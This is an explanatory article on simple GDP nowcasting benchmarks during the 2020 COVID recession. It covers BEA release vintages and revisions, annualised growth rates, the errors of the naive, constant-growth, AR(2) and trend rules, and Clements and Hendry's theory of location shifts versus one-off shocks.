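# Simple GDP nowcasts in sharp recessions and the value of timely data: the COVID-19 downturn

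## What a nowcast is, and what happened to output in 2020

A nowcast is an estimate of a quarter's growth in gross domestic product (GDP) made before the first official figure comes out. GDP is the value of the goods and services a country produces less the value of those it uses up in production. The word "nowcast" combines "now" and "forecasting" and came to economics from meteorology. Unlike weather forecasters, who know today's weather, economists have to estimate the present and even the recent past. Central banks are the main users of nowcasts because they have to set policy before the official accounts cover the current state of the economy.

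The target quarter is the quarter whose growth the nowcaster estimates. Economists usually judge a nowcasting method against a benchmark, a simple forecast built from past GDP alone, such as the guess that growth will equal last quarter's. In 2020 US output collapsed in one quarter and mostly recovered in the next. These benchmarks missed by tens of percentage points, partly because GDP figures appear late.

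### The release calendar

The second quarter of 2020 ended on 30 June, but the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, did not publish the first official growth figure for it until 30 July. In *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2020 (Advance Estimate) and Annual Update* (2020), BEA reported that real (inflation-adjusted) GDP fell at an annual rate of 32.9% and warned that the source data were still incomplete. BEA revised the fall to 31.7% in *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2020 (Second Estimate)* (2020), published on 27 August, and to 31.4% in its third estimate (BEA, 2020), published on 30 September.

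The delay arises because BEA assembles GDP from surveys, trade statistics, tax records and budget data, many of which other agencies collect. A month after the quarter ends, some of these data have not arrived, so BEA fills the gaps with assumptions and replaces them as the data come in. In August 2020 it found that inventories and consumer spending had fallen less than first estimated. In September it raised its estimate of spending on services and lowered its estimates of exports and investment in intellectual property.

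Revision continues for years. In its annual updates, BEA reopens several years of accounts to add data from the large annual surveys and tax tabulations and to recalculate the seasonal adjustment. Some of these data take years to arrive. According to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), the newest tax tabulations available for the September 2026 update were those for 2023. That update starts with the first quarter of 2021, so it does not cover 2020. The last update that did was released a year earlier, with BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025).

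A vintage is the data as they stood on a given date. Vintages matter first because they show what a forecaster could have known at the time. In the US release of May 2020, as reproduced by the New Jersey business association NJBIA, growth in the last quarter of 2019 is 2.1%. The advance estimate for the first quarter of 2020 did not appear until the end of April. So for nearly all of that month, while much of the country was under stay-at-home orders, the newest official growth rate was a healthy one from before the pandemic. Anyone forecasting from past GDP alone had no figures that covered the pandemic.

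This is also why economists who test a nowcasting model afterwards try to use only the data vintages that existed at the time. The resulting nowcast is a reconstruction, often made with a model that did not yet exist then. In *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023) built a reconstruction that runs from 2006 and covers the pandemic.

### Errors, and which figure to measure them against

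The forecast error is the official growth rate minus the nowcast, so it changes when the official rate is revised. Suppose a forecaster had put growth in 2020 Q2 at −30%. Against the advance estimate of −32.9%, the nowcast was too optimistic, with an error of −2.9 percentage points and a squared error of 8.4. Against the third estimate of −31.4%, the error is −1.4 and its square about 2.0. Against BEA's current figure of −28.0%, the nowcast is too pessimistic, with an error of +2.0 and a squared error of 4.0.

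To score a method over many quarters, economists average the squared errors. The result is the mean squared forecast error, or MSFE:

MSFE = (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n

where e₁ to eₙ are the errors in n quarters. Its square root, the RMSFE, is back in percentage points and so is easier to read. Lower is better for both. Errors of 1 and −2 points give an MSFE of 2.5 and an RMSFE of about 1.6. Add a third quarter with an error of 30 points and the MSFE jumps to about 302, the RMSFE to 17.4. Squaring makes a single huge miss outweigh any number of ordinary ones, which is most of what there is to know about averages that include 2020.

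The reconstructed nowcasts of Almuzara and colleagues for 2006 Q2 to 2019 Q4 give a sense of the usual error. Taken on the day before each advance estimate, they have an MSFE of 1.3 against the advance estimates and 2.1 against the third estimates, or an RMSFE of roughly 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points. The errors differ only because the same nowcasts are compared with different official figures.

### What an annual rate means

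The headline fall of 32.9% did not mean that a third of the economy vanished between spring and summer. BEA publishes quarterly growth at annual rates: it takes the change over one quarter and compounds it over four. If q is the quarterly change written as a fraction, the annualised growth rate is

(1 + q)⁴ − 1

The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, a think tank that works on US public finances, put the one-quarter fall, before annualizing, at 9.5%. That left output at 0.905 of the previous quarter's level, and 0.905 raised to the fourth power is 0.671, a fall of 32.9%. The decline did not continue at that pace, but if it had done so for a full year, the economy would have shrunk by about a third, as the Congressional Research Service explained to members of Congress in *Understanding the Second-Quarter Fall in GDP* (2020).

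For small changes, the annualised rate is close to four times the quarterly one. For changes as large as those of 2020, compounding makes annualised falls smaller than four times the quarterly change and annualised rises larger. A quarterly fall of 9.5% becomes −32.9%, while a quarterly rise of 9.5% becomes +43.8%. Compounding also affects forecast errors unevenly, so misjudging quarterly growth by one percentage point would produce an annualised error of about 3 points in the second quarter of 2020 and about 5 points in the third.

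The convention also made the third-quarter recovery look complete when it was only partial. The advance estimate, released in the autumn, was +33.1%, which is easy to misread as cancelling −32.9%. If output in the first quarter of 2020 is set at 100, a fall of 9.5% takes it to 90.5. An annual rate of +33.1% is a quarterly rise of 7.4%, and that rise applies to the smaller base, so output gets back only to 97.2. A full return to 100 would have needed growth of 10.5% in the quarter, or about 49% at an annual rate.

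### The official figures

BEA attributed the collapse to the response to the virus. States issued stay-at-home orders in March and April and partly lifted them in some areas in May and June, and businesses and consumers cancelled, restricted or redirected their spending. Twenty of the 22 industry groups in the accounts contributed to the decline. Health care contributed most to the fall in consumer spending on services.

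The table below compares the early estimates, mostly from Almuzara and colleagues, with the current ones from *Real Gross Domestic Product*, a BEA series on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service. The last column uses the matching FRED series of levels, also called *Real Gross Domestic Product*, in 2017 dollars.

| Quarter | Advance estimate | Third estimate | Latest revision | Level, latest revision (2019 Q4 = 100) |
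|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 Q4 | – | +2.1 | +2.8 | 100.0 |
| 2020 Q1 | −4.8 | −5.0 | −5.2 | 98.7 |
| 2020 Q2 | −32.9 | −31.4 | −28.0 | 90.9 |
| 2020 Q3 | +33.1 | +33.4 | +34.9 | 98.0 |
| 2020 Q4 | +4.0 | +4.3 | +4.6 | 99.1 |

*US real GDP growth, % at annualised rates, and the level of real GDP.*

Revisions have changed the second-quarter estimate most. Between the advance estimate and the latest revision, the annualised fall shrank by 4.9 percentage points, several times the typical pre-pandemic nowcast error. Without annualising, the quarterly fall shrank from 9.5% to 7.9%. The revised data still show a collapse and a rebound, but the revisions limit how finely anyone can rank two nowcasts that were both near −30%.

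The target itself is also uncertain. BEA has a second measure of output, gross domestic income, which is based on incomes and should in principle equal GDP. In August 2020, BEA estimated that gross domestic income had fallen 33.1% in the second quarter and GDP 31.7%.

European statistical offices publish plain quarterly changes, so a reader who puts their headlines next to American ones will think Europe got off lightly. On the same footing the order is reversed:

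| Quarter | United States | Euro area | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 Q1 | −1.3 | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| 2020 Q2 | −7.9 | −11.1 | −19.5 |
| 2020 Q3 | +7.8 | +11.5 | +16.9 |
| 2020 Q4 | +1.1 | +0.4 | +1.3 |

*Real GDP, % change on the previous quarter, not annualised. US and euro area: latest revisions. UK: March 2021 vintage.*

The euro area rates are calculated from the levels in FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product for Euro Area (20 Countries)*, and the UK rates come from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The UK's second-quarter rate would be −58% if annualized.

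European figures were revised in a similar way. RTÉ's *UK GDP slumped slightly less than first thought in Q2* reports that the British figure was revised from a first estimate of −20.4% to −19.8%, and it was later revised to −19.5%. In spring 2021 Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, put euro-area growth in the last quarter of 2020 at −0.7%. The current figure is +0.4%, so a nowcast that matched the sign of the earlier estimate now has the wrong sign.

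Differences in measurement may explain some of the gap between Britain and its neighbours. The ONS measures the volume of health and education services by counting activity, which falls when schools close and hospitals postpone operations. It noted that other countries had not adopted such indicators as widely in their early estimates. In current prices, second-quarter output fell 13.5% in Britain and 11.2% in France, a much smaller gap than in real terms, where the falls were 19.5% and 13.5%.

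### How much of a V

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, keeps the accepted chronology of US recessions. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021) places the peak in February 2020 and the trough in April. The recession lasted two months, the shortest on record; the previous shortest, in 1980, lasted six. NBER's usual definition requires a decline of more than a few months, but the committee made an exception because this one was so deep and widespread. The committee announced the date of the trough fifteen months after it occurred.

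Activity reached its trough in April 2020, the first month of the second quarter, and rose in May and June. Quarterly growth compares the average of three months with the average of the three before, so the second quarter still had the worst growth rate in the postwar accounts.

Economists call a recession V-shaped when the level of output falls steeply, spends little time at the bottom and climbs steeply back. Such recessions are awkward for forecasters because growth rates swing from a very large negative number to a very large positive one in adjacent quarters. The 2020 recession fits that description well. This does not mean that output returned to its pre-recession level, which is hard to judge from growth rates.

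On the latest figures, US real GDP fell 9.1% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. By the last quarter of 2020 it had recovered about nine-tenths of that loss and was 0.9% below its starting point. This comparison somewhat overstates the recovery, because an economy normally grows over a year. If GDP would otherwise have grown by 2% over 2020 (an assumption for illustration), it ended the year nearly 3% below where it would have been.

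The V-shaped recovery also looked less complete in the data available at the time. In March 2021 Eurostat put US GDP at the end of 2020 at 2.4% below its level a year earlier, and euro area GDP at 4.9% below. In the current data, the euro area gap is 3.7%. The ONS accounts published that month put UK GDP 7.3% below its level a year earlier. Later in 2021 the economics blog Calculated Risk (2021) reported that US GDP had passed its previous peak in the second quarter of that year. The revised series shows this happening one quarter earlier.

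The usual comparison is with the recession of 2008–09, which was shallower and much slower. US GDP shrank for four quarters in a row, at annual rates of 2.1%, 8.5%, 4.5% and 0.7%, for a total loss of 4.0%. It did not regain its mid-2008 level until the end of 2010. In Britain, output fell by no more than 2.1% in any quarter of that recession, according to an ONS review of the pandemic's effects.

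## The simple benchmarks and their errors in 2020

Five benchmarks are in common use, and all need only the official GDP series. In the formulas below, Y is the level of real GDP and y is its annualised growth rate. The target quarter is t, the quarter before it is t−1, and a hat marks a forecast.

### The five rules

The zero-growth forecast is that output will stay where it was:

Ŷₜ = Yₜ₋₁, which means ŷₜ = 0

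The no-change forecast uses only the last published level. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, use it as their benchmark for US GDP in current prices. They admit that it is weak because it leaves out both economic growth and inflation. In ordinary times its forecasts are almost always too low.

The no-change forecast carries forward the growth rate instead of the level:

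ŷₜ = yₜ₋₁

Economists call both of these rules "naive", and "no change" can describe either, but their forecasts differed widely in 2020. In FRED's data as of December 2020, second-quarter GDP was $17.30 trillion at 2012 prices. Assuming no change in the level gives $17.30 trillion again for the third quarter, while assuming no change in growth gives a second quarterly fall of 9%, to $15.75 trillion. Actual output was $18.58 trillion.

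The constant-growth forecast is the average of past growth rates:

ŷₜ = ȳ

It uses the whole history of growth, or as much of it as the forecaster chooses to average. Siliverstovs (2021), in *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality*, calls it the historical-mean model and starts the average in 1970. The same rule, written for the level of GDP, is a random walk with drift:

log Yₜ = log Yₜ₋₁ + d + eₜ

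Here d, the drift, is average growth per quarter, and e is an unpredictable disturbance. Each quarter, output grows by d plus e from its level in the previous quarter. After a slump, the rule predicts normal growth from the lower level, with no catching up.

A straight-line trend makes the opposite assumption:

Ŷₜ = a + b·t

The forecaster chooses a and b so that the line passes as close as possible to past levels of GDP. The latest level counts no more than earlier ones. If output has dropped far below the line, the rule predicts that it will return to the line next quarter.

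The second-order autoregression, or AR(2), predicts growth from its own last two values:

ŷₜ = α₀ + α₁yₜ₋₁ + α₂yₜ₋₂

The forecaster estimates the three coefficients by regression on past growth. According to Siliverstovs, economists routinely use this benchmark for US GDP. Two of the simpler rules are special cases of it. It becomes the constant-growth forecast when α₁ and α₂ are zero, and the no-change forecast when α₁ is one and the other two coefficients are zero.

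### Why such crude rules are hard to beat in calm times

Simple rules forecast better than one might expect. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* cites a study by Morlidge in which half of the forecasts at several businesses did no better than the naive no-change forecast.

Such rules work well for US growth between recessions. These calculations use DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (GDP) (line 1)*, a December 2024 copy of BEA's series. From the third quarter of 2009 to the end of 2019, annualised growth averaged 2.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points and a range of −1.4% to +5.3%. A constant forecast of 2.3% would have had an RMSFE of 1.5 points, compared with 2.3 for the no-change forecast and 2.9 for the zero-growth forecast.

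The constant does so well because growth in one quarter reveals little about growth in the next. Over that decade the correlation between adjacent quarters was about −0.1. If growth varies around a fixed average with variance σ², a forecaster who knows the average has an MSFE of σ². The no-change forecast adds the noise of the previous quarter to that of the target quarter:

MSFE (no change) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

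where ρ is the correlation between adjacent quarters. With no correlation, the no-change forecast has twice the MSFE of the constant. It wins only if ρ is above one half, and quarterly US growth was nowhere near that.

The autoregression can gain only a little from the weak correlation between quarters. If the true coefficients were α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.1, knowing the last two quarters would lower the MSFE by 12%. At a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the RMSFE would fall by about a tenth of a point.

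Estimation error can easily cancel a gain of that size. Each coefficient estimated from n quarters of data adds roughly σ²/n to the MSFE. With 40 quarters, estimating one average adds 2.5%, and estimating the three coefficients of an AR(2) adds 7.5%. The zero-growth and no-change forecasts have no coefficients to estimate, so they avoid this error. In Siliverstovs's real-time comparison, the AR(2)'s MSFE during expansions was up to a fifth higher than that of the historical mean.

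Unlike the other simple benchmarks, the fitted trend can be badly wrong even in calm periods. A line fitted to output levels from 2010 to 2019 is 1.2% below actual output at the end of the decade. The rule assumes that output returns to the line within one quarter, so for the first quarter of 2020 it predicts a fall unrelated to the pandemic, at an annual rate of 2.7%. Each 1% gap between output and the line distorts the growth forecast by about 4 percentage points at an annual rate.

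### The four quarters of 2020

The worked example below applies the rules to the newest GDP figures available on the day before each advance estimate. For the preceding quarter, the newest figure was BEA's third estimate, then four or five weeks old. The first-quarter forecasts start from BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter and Year 2019 (Third Estimate)* (2020), which put growth at 2.1% in each of the last two quarters of 2019. Almuzara and colleagues list the third estimates used as later inputs and the advance estimates used as outcomes.

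Two of the rules need numbers chosen in advance. The constant-growth rule uses 2.3%, BEA's figure for the expansion from 2009 to 2019. The autoregression uses α₀ = 1.4, α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.1, which are round values for illustration and imply average growth of 1.4 / (1 − 0.4), or 2.3%. The trend is the line fitted to 2010–2019 and is not refitted.

| Rule | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | RMSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
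| *Advance estimate* | −4.8 | −32.9 | +33.1 | +4.0 | |
| No change in growth | +2.1 (−6.9) | −5.0 (−27.9) | −31.4 (+64.5) | +33.4 (−29.4) | 38.2 |
| Zero growth | 0.0 (−4.8) | 0.0 (−32.9) | 0.0 (+33.1) | 0.0 (+4.0) | 23.5 |
| Constant growth | +2.3 (−7.1) | +2.3 (−35.2) | +2.3 (+30.8) | +2.3 (+1.7) | 23.7 |
| AR(2) | +2.2 (−7.0) | +0.1 (−33.0) | −8.5 (+41.6) | +8.3 (−4.3) | 26.9 |
| Fitted trend | −2.7 (−2.7) | +5.1 (−33.2) | +49.2 (−14.0) | +12.7 (−8.3) | 18.5 |

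*Forecasts of annualised US growth in 2020, %, with errors in brackets, in percentage points. The trend's forecasts and errors use the December 2024 data throughout, in which growth was −5.5, −28.1, +35.2 and +4.4.*

In the first quarter most of the rules were about 7 points too optimistic, which would have been a terrible result in any other year. In the second quarter all five missed by roughly 30 points. The no-change forecast came closest because it carried forward the 5.0% fall of the first quarter. The autoregression gave that fall less weight:

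1.4 + 0.3 × (−5.0) + 0.1 × 2.1 = 0.1

So it forecast stagnation for the worst quarter in the postwar accounts. Properly estimated coefficients would not have helped. Siliverstovs's MSFEs with and without 2020 imply that his AR(2), estimated on data since 1970, forecast second-quarter growth of roughly +1%.

The forecasts for the third quarter were much further apart. The no-change rule predicted a second collapse as large as the one before, just as the economy was reopening, and missed by 64.5 points. That one error makes up 71% of its squared errors for the year. The autoregression repeated the mistake on a smaller scale:

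1.4 + 0.3 × (−31.4) + 0.1 × (−5.0) = −8.5

The constant-growth and zero-growth forecasts each missed the rebound by a little over 30 percentage points. Only the trend rule predicted a large rise, but its forecast was too high because it assumed output would return fully to its previous path.

By the fourth quarter, the rules that don't use recent growth were accurate again, with errors of 4.0 points for zero growth and 1.7 points for constant growth. The no-change forecast was still off by 29.4 points because it was for a repeat of the third quarter's rebound.

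These errors are so large partly because the growth rates are annualised. On quarterly rates, the RMSFE for the year is 9.8 points for the no-change forecast and 6.1 for zero growth, so the ranking is the same and the errors are still very large. Iacone and colleagues found a similar jump in the error of their zero-growth benchmark for GDP in current prices. Its root mean squared error, on quarterly rates, was 1.66 points over the 80 quarters to the end of 2019, and adding three quarters of 2020 raised it to 3.77.

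The ranking in the table is not very reliable. Zero growth, the worst of the three simplest rules in the 2010s, has a slightly lower RMSFE than constant growth in 2020, but only against the advance estimates. Against the December 2024 data, constant growth does slightly better, with an RMSFE of 22.7 compared with 22.8 for zero growth. The trend has the lowest RMSFE of all (the fair comparison is with zero growth's 22.8 on the same data) because it assumes that any slump ends at once, which was nearly true in 2020. The recovery from the 2008–09 slump was much slower, so the same assumption would have produced forecasts of a boom quarter after quarter.

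### Missing information and misplaced extrapolation

The errors of 2020 have two separate causes, and the second and third quarters show them almost in isolation.

The GDP data available for forecasting the second quarter contained little information about the lockdowns. Stay-at-home orders began only in March, so the first quarter included two months of mostly normal activity and a few weeks of disruption. The first-quarter figure of −5.0% was the only sign of the lockdowns in the GDP series, and nothing in the series indicated that the next figure would be six times as large. The five rules therefore produced forecasts within about 10 points of one another despite their very different assumptions, and all the forecasts were far too high.

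By the third quarter the collapse was in the data, and what counted was how each rule used it. The constant-growth and no-change forecasts are the two ends of a single family:

ŷₜ = 2.3 + φ(yₜ₋₁ − 2.3)

The weight φ is the share of last quarter's departure from average that the forecaster expects to continue. At φ = 0 the formula gives constant growth and at φ = 1 it gives no change. After a second quarter of −31.4%, the error for the third quarter is

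33.1 − ŷₜ = 30.8 + 33.7φ

Even a forecaster who ignored the collapse entirely would have missed by 30.8 points, because they lacked information about the reopening. Each increase of 0.1 in φ adds 3.4 points to the error. More than half of the no-change forecast's 64.5-point error comes from projecting the slump forward. The next section explains why a rule that would be sensible after a lasting change produces such large errors after a temporary one.

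Newer GDP data could even make a no-change forecast less accurate. Until 30 July 2020, the latest official growth rate was −5.0%, and a no-change forecast for the third quarter would have missed by 38.1 percentage points. On that day, BEA published a rate of −32.9% for the second quarter, and the error of an updated forecast rose to 66.0 points. The new figure was close to the true second-quarter rate, but the forecast assumed that growth would stay at that rate in the third quarter.

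O’Trakoun (2022), in *Business forecasting during the pandemic*, found a similar pattern in monthly US sales of cars and light trucks. He compared two models that use only past sales, both with data up to March 2020. The first builds each month's forecast on its forecast for the month before, while the second predicts each month directly from the data up to March. The first model extended the March fall further into the future. It was more accurate from April to June, though it still predicted too small a decline. By the third quarter, sales were much closer to the second model's forecasts. For forecasts one month ahead, the first model's average error rose from 1.8% before the pandemic to 11.4% during it.

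The autoregression has a further weakness that does not show in the table, where its coefficients are held fixed. Forecasters normally re-estimate them as new figures come in. In the simplest version, with one lag, fitted to the December 2024 data from 2009 to the end of 2019, the coefficient on last quarter's growth is −0.1. Adding the first three quarters of 2020 changes it to −0.7, because a 28% fall followed by a 35% rise outweighs a decade of ordinary quarters. Given the third-quarter rebound, the refitted equation predicts that output will fall at an annual rate of 22% in the fourth quarter, when it actually rose by about 4%.

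### Whether the comparison is fair

An obvious objection is that beating these benchmarks is no achievement, because they take no account of lockdowns. By late April 2020 everyone knew that shops, restaurants and schools were closed, and no competent forecaster would have put second-quarter growth at zero or +2.3%.

A simple benchmark should exclude the news that shops were closed, because its purpose is to measure how much a forecaster could have learned from past GDP alone. Unemployment benefit claims and card payments are also information from outside the GDP series. The difference between the benchmark's error and a nowcast's error measures the value of such information, provided that the forecaster used it well. For the second quarter of 2020, a nowcast of −30% has a squared error of 8.4 against the advance estimate, compared with 1,082 for a forecast of zero growth, and almost none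 of that improvement could have come from past GDP.

A better coefficient on last quarter's growth would not have closed the gap either. The value of φ that minimises the RMSFE over the four quarters is about −0.34, which means forecasting that each quarter will partly reverse the one before. Nobody had reason to choose that value at the start of 2020, and it would only have lowered the RMSFE from 23.7 to 22.3.

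The objection is stronger as a warning that the benchmark was easy to beat. A forecaster who guessed −15% for the second quarter, just from a sense that things were bad, would have missed by almost 18 points but still had a squared error 70% below that of zero growth. Beating the benchmark in that quarter shows that a method contained some outside information, but judging how well it processed that information requires comparing nowcasts with each other.

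The defence of the benchmarks only partly covers the no-change forecast's error of 64.5 points in the third quarter, because less than half of that error reflects missing information. The rest comes from the rule itself. Counting the whole error as the value of timely data credits the data with avoiding a mistake that constant growth avoids without them. Suppose a nowcast missed the third quarter by 8 points, which is more than five times the usual error of constant growth in the 2010s. Its squared error would be 98% smaller than the no-change forecast's and 93% smaller than constant growth's. The share of squared error that remains is more than four times as large in the comparison with constant growth.

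## Lasting breaks and one-off shocks

The no-change forecast missed growth in the third quarter of 2020 by 64.5 points because it assumes that the latest growth rate will continue. After some events, forecasters should make that assumption. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry developed the best-known theory of such events in the 1990s.

*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) compares two theories of economic forecasting. The older one assumes that the forecasting model represents the economy well and that the economy's structure will stay much the same. A forecaster can then use whichever model fits the past best, and future errors should be about as large as past ones. Clements and Hendry's theory assumes instead that every model is a simplification, wrong in many ways, and that economies evolve and occasionally shift abruptly. Under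 these assumptions, forecast failure can occur, meaning that forecasts are much less accurate than users expected from the model's past record. Their main result is that a wrong model rarely causes forecast failure by itself, while an abrupt shift can cause it even in a model that was exactly right until then.

### Why a wrong model can still be unbiased

Suppose that growth depends on one other variable, z, such as the growth of bank lending:

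yₜ = m + b(zₜ − k) + eₜ

Here m is average growth, k is the average of z, b is the effect of z on growth, and e is an unpredictable disturbance that averages zero. A forecaster who has never heard of z forecasts m every quarter, which is the constant-growth forecast. The error is

yₜ − m = b(zₜ − k) + eₜ

Over time z averages k, so the first term averages zero and so does the whole error. Leaving out z makes the forecasts less precise, but they are not too high or too low on average. If e has a standard deviation of 1.2 points and the term in z has a standard deviation of 0.9, the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5. There is no forecast failure, because the errors had the same spread in the past.

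Now let average growth change from m to m*. Even a forecaster who includes z, and has both b and k exactly right, makes the error

yₜ − ŷₜ = (m* − m) + eₜ

The term in brackets does not average out, so it biases every forecast until the forecaster changes m. A lasting change in the average value of a series is called a location shift. Re-estimating the average on all the data reduces this bias only slowly. If the shift comes after 40 stable quarters, the full-sample average four quarters later still misses 40/44 of the change, or 91%.

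A change in b does much less damage. If b becomes b*, the error is

yₜ − ŷₜ = (b* − b)(zₜ − k) + eₜ

which again averages zero. With the numbers above, doubling b raises the standard deviation of the errors from 1.2 to 1.5 points. A 3-point fall in average growth, by comparison, raises the RMSFE from 1.2 to 3.2 points, and nearly all the forecasts are too high.

Omitting a variable z from a forecasting model is harmless only while the average of z does not change. If that average moves from k to k*, average growth moves by b(k* − k), where b is the effect of z on growth, and the forecaster faces a location shift without knowing its cause. A new virus is an extreme example, since its value had always been zero and leaving it out of growth models had not harmed forecasts.

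### Models that pull back to an old equilibrium

Changes in other coefficients can also move the average. Castle, Hendry and Kitov (2013), in *Forecasting and Nowcasting Macroeconomic Variables*, show this with a simulated series:

xₜ = c + ρxₜ₋₁ + zₜ + eₜ

in which z varies around zero. They halve ρ from 0.8 to 0.4 for five periods and then restore it. When c is zero, forecasts from the old equation barely suffer. When c is 10, they are disastrous. The series varies around a long-run average of c/(1 − ρ), which is zero for any ρ if c is zero. With c at 10, halving ρ moves it from 50 to 16.7, so the change in slope is also a location shift.

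In another experiment they halve ρ, raise c from 10 to 50, give z an average of 10 and leave it out of the forecasting equation. Almost everything about the equation is now wrong, but there is no forecast failure because the long-run average, (c + 10)/(1 − ρ), is 100 both before and after the change.

In the bad case, without the random noise, the series starts at 50 and falls to 30, 22, 18.8, 17.5 and 17.0. The old equation forecasts these five values as 50, 34, 27.6, 25.0 and 24.0. Every forecast is too high, and from the second one on, each is also above the previous value of the series, so the equation predicts a recovery towards 50 while the series is still falling.

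Many economic models have this property by design, because they contain an equilibrium to which the economy returns. Let x be the level of output in per cent, measured against some fixed path, and let a fraction a of any gap from the equilibrium μ close each quarter:

xₜ − xₜ₋₁ = −a(xₜ₋₁ − μ) + eₜ

If the equilibrium falls by s and the forecaster keeps using the old μ, the average error is −as every quarter. Suppose output settles 4% below its old path and the model assumes that 25% of any gap closes each quarter. The model then predicts 1% of catch-up growth every quarter, or about 4 points at an annual rate, but none occurs. The fitted trend in the previous section is the extreme case, which predicts that the whole gap will close at once.

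Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, find the same weakness in most models economists use, including ordinary autoregressions. The illustrative AR(2) from the previous section gives weights of 0.3 and 0.1 to the last two growth rates, so after a lasting fall in average growth, its forecasts would drop by 40% of the fall and remain too high by the other 60%.

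The no-change forecast avoids this problem because it has no average to return to. As Clements and Hendry point out, the latest growth rate comes from the economy itself, so it already reflects the new average, any changed coefficients and all the variables the forecaster left out. That makes the rule a robust device, which adapts quickly after a location shift, though its forecasts are noisier. It still misses the shift itself as badly as any other rule, and they concede that it tracks outcomes after the event more than it forecasts them.

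### Five kinds of disturbance

Economists often use "break" for several different things, and a forecaster should respond to them differently.

The slowdown in US growth is an example of a location shift, though a gradual one. Stock and Watson (2025), in *Recovering from COVID*, put average GDP growth at 3.5% a year from 1960 to 1989 and 2.5% from 1990 to 2019. That difference has a large effect over a generation, but it is too small to make the no-change forecast more accurate than the old average. If growth is uncorrelated between quarters, the no-change forecast's MSFE before any shift is higher than the average's by σ², where σ is the standard deviation of growth. A shift of size s adds s² to the MSFE of the old average, so the no-change forecast is better only if s exceeds σ, which was 1.5 points in the 2010s.

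A one-off shock lasts one or a few periods and does not change a series' long-run average. The US government sent out payments of up to $600 per person in January 2021 and up to $1,400 in March. Personal income jumped in both months and fell back after each jump. A forecaster who treated the January jump as a new growth rate would have predicted far too much income for February.

A change in volatility alters the usual size of the surprises. It does not bias the forecasts, but it makes the error margins around them too wide or too narrow. US growth became much steadier in the mid-1980s, a change known as the Great Moderation. Giacomini and Rossi (2014), in *Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments*, cite a study by McConnell and Perez-Quiros of growth from 1953 to 1999. The study dates the drop in variance to 1984 and finds no change in average growth, although its period overlaps heavily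 with Stock and Watson's. A shift of a point or so in the average is hard to detect in a series this noisy.

The relation between two series can change while each behaves much as before. Giacomini and Rossi give the example of the interest-rate spread, the gap between long-term and short-term rates. It predicted US output growth well in the early 1980s and then lost its predictive power. This is the change from b to b* in the algebra above.

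Finally, the economy may not have changed, and the latest figure may just be wrong. British output fell in the second quarter of 2008, but as Castle, Hendry and Kitov note, the ONS missed the decline at the time. Forecasters who relied on the published figure therefore started from too high a level of output.

### Three shocks of the same size

The error from confusing a lasting change with a temporary one is easy to work out. Suppose growth has been at its average and then comes in d points below it, with no other noise. In the first case below, growth stays at the lower rate. In the second, it returns to average at once, so output stays below its old path but falls no further behind. In the third, an equally large rise follows the fall and returns output to its old path, or nearly so when the changes are large.

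| Growth relative to its average | Errors of constant growth | Errors of no change | Squared errors, constant growth | Squared errors, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting fall: −d, −d, −d | −d, −d, −d | −d, 0, 0 | 3d² | d² |
| Single fall: −d, 0, 0 | −d, 0, 0 | −d, +d, 0 | d² | 2d² |
| Fall and rebound: −d, +d, 0 | −d, +d, 0 | −d, +2d, −d | 2d² | 6d² |

*Forecast errors over three quarters, and the sum of their squares.*

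All the forecasts miss the initial fall in growth by d. If the fall lasts, the no-change forecast is exactly right from then on, while the constant-growth forecast keeps missing by d, which adds d² to its total squared error each quarter. If growth falls for only one quarter, the no-change forecast misses once more because it predicts a repeat. If growth rebounds before returning to normal, that second miss is twice as large, and the no-change forecast misses again when growth returns to normal.

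The 2020 figures are close to this last pattern. With d at 33 points, the algebra gives no-change errors of −33, +66 and −33 for the last three quarters of the year. Against the advance estimates, the actual errors were −27.9, +64.5 and −29.4. The sum of squared errors for the no-change forecast was 2.6 times that for constant growth, compared with 3 times in the table. The no-change forecast did a little better than the algebra implies, partly because its second-quarter forecast repeated the first-quarter fall instead of average growth.

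### When only one bad quarter is known

The first figure is −d in all three cases, so a forecaster using only GDP cannot tell them apart until the next figure is published. More sophisticated statistics would not help, because a single observation after the event fits all three equally well.

What the forecaster can do is attach probabilities to the cases. Let p be the probability that the fall will last and r the probability of an equal rebound. Expected growth next quarter is then (p − r)d below average. In the family of rules from the previous section, where φ is the share of last quarter's departure from average that the forecaster carries forward, the value with the lowest expected squared error is

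φ = p − r

A forecaster who is certain the fall will last should use the no-change forecast (φ = 1). One who thinks the fall is as likely to reverse as to last should forecast average growth (φ = 0), and one who is certain of a full rebound should forecast a rise as large as the fall (φ = −1). The latest GDP figure gives the value of d but no information about p or r.

Past recessions would have been a poor guide to those probabilities in 2020. According to Stock and Watson, this was the first US business cycle since 1960 in which GDP regained its pre-recession trend, so a forecaster who relied on that history would have thought a full recovery very unlikely. The GDP data available in July 2020 showed two quarters of decline, the second far steeper than the first. This could easily have been the start of a lasting slump, since real location shifts usually happen gradually rather than in a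 clean step. The next GDP figure, in the autumn, was the first to show the rebound.

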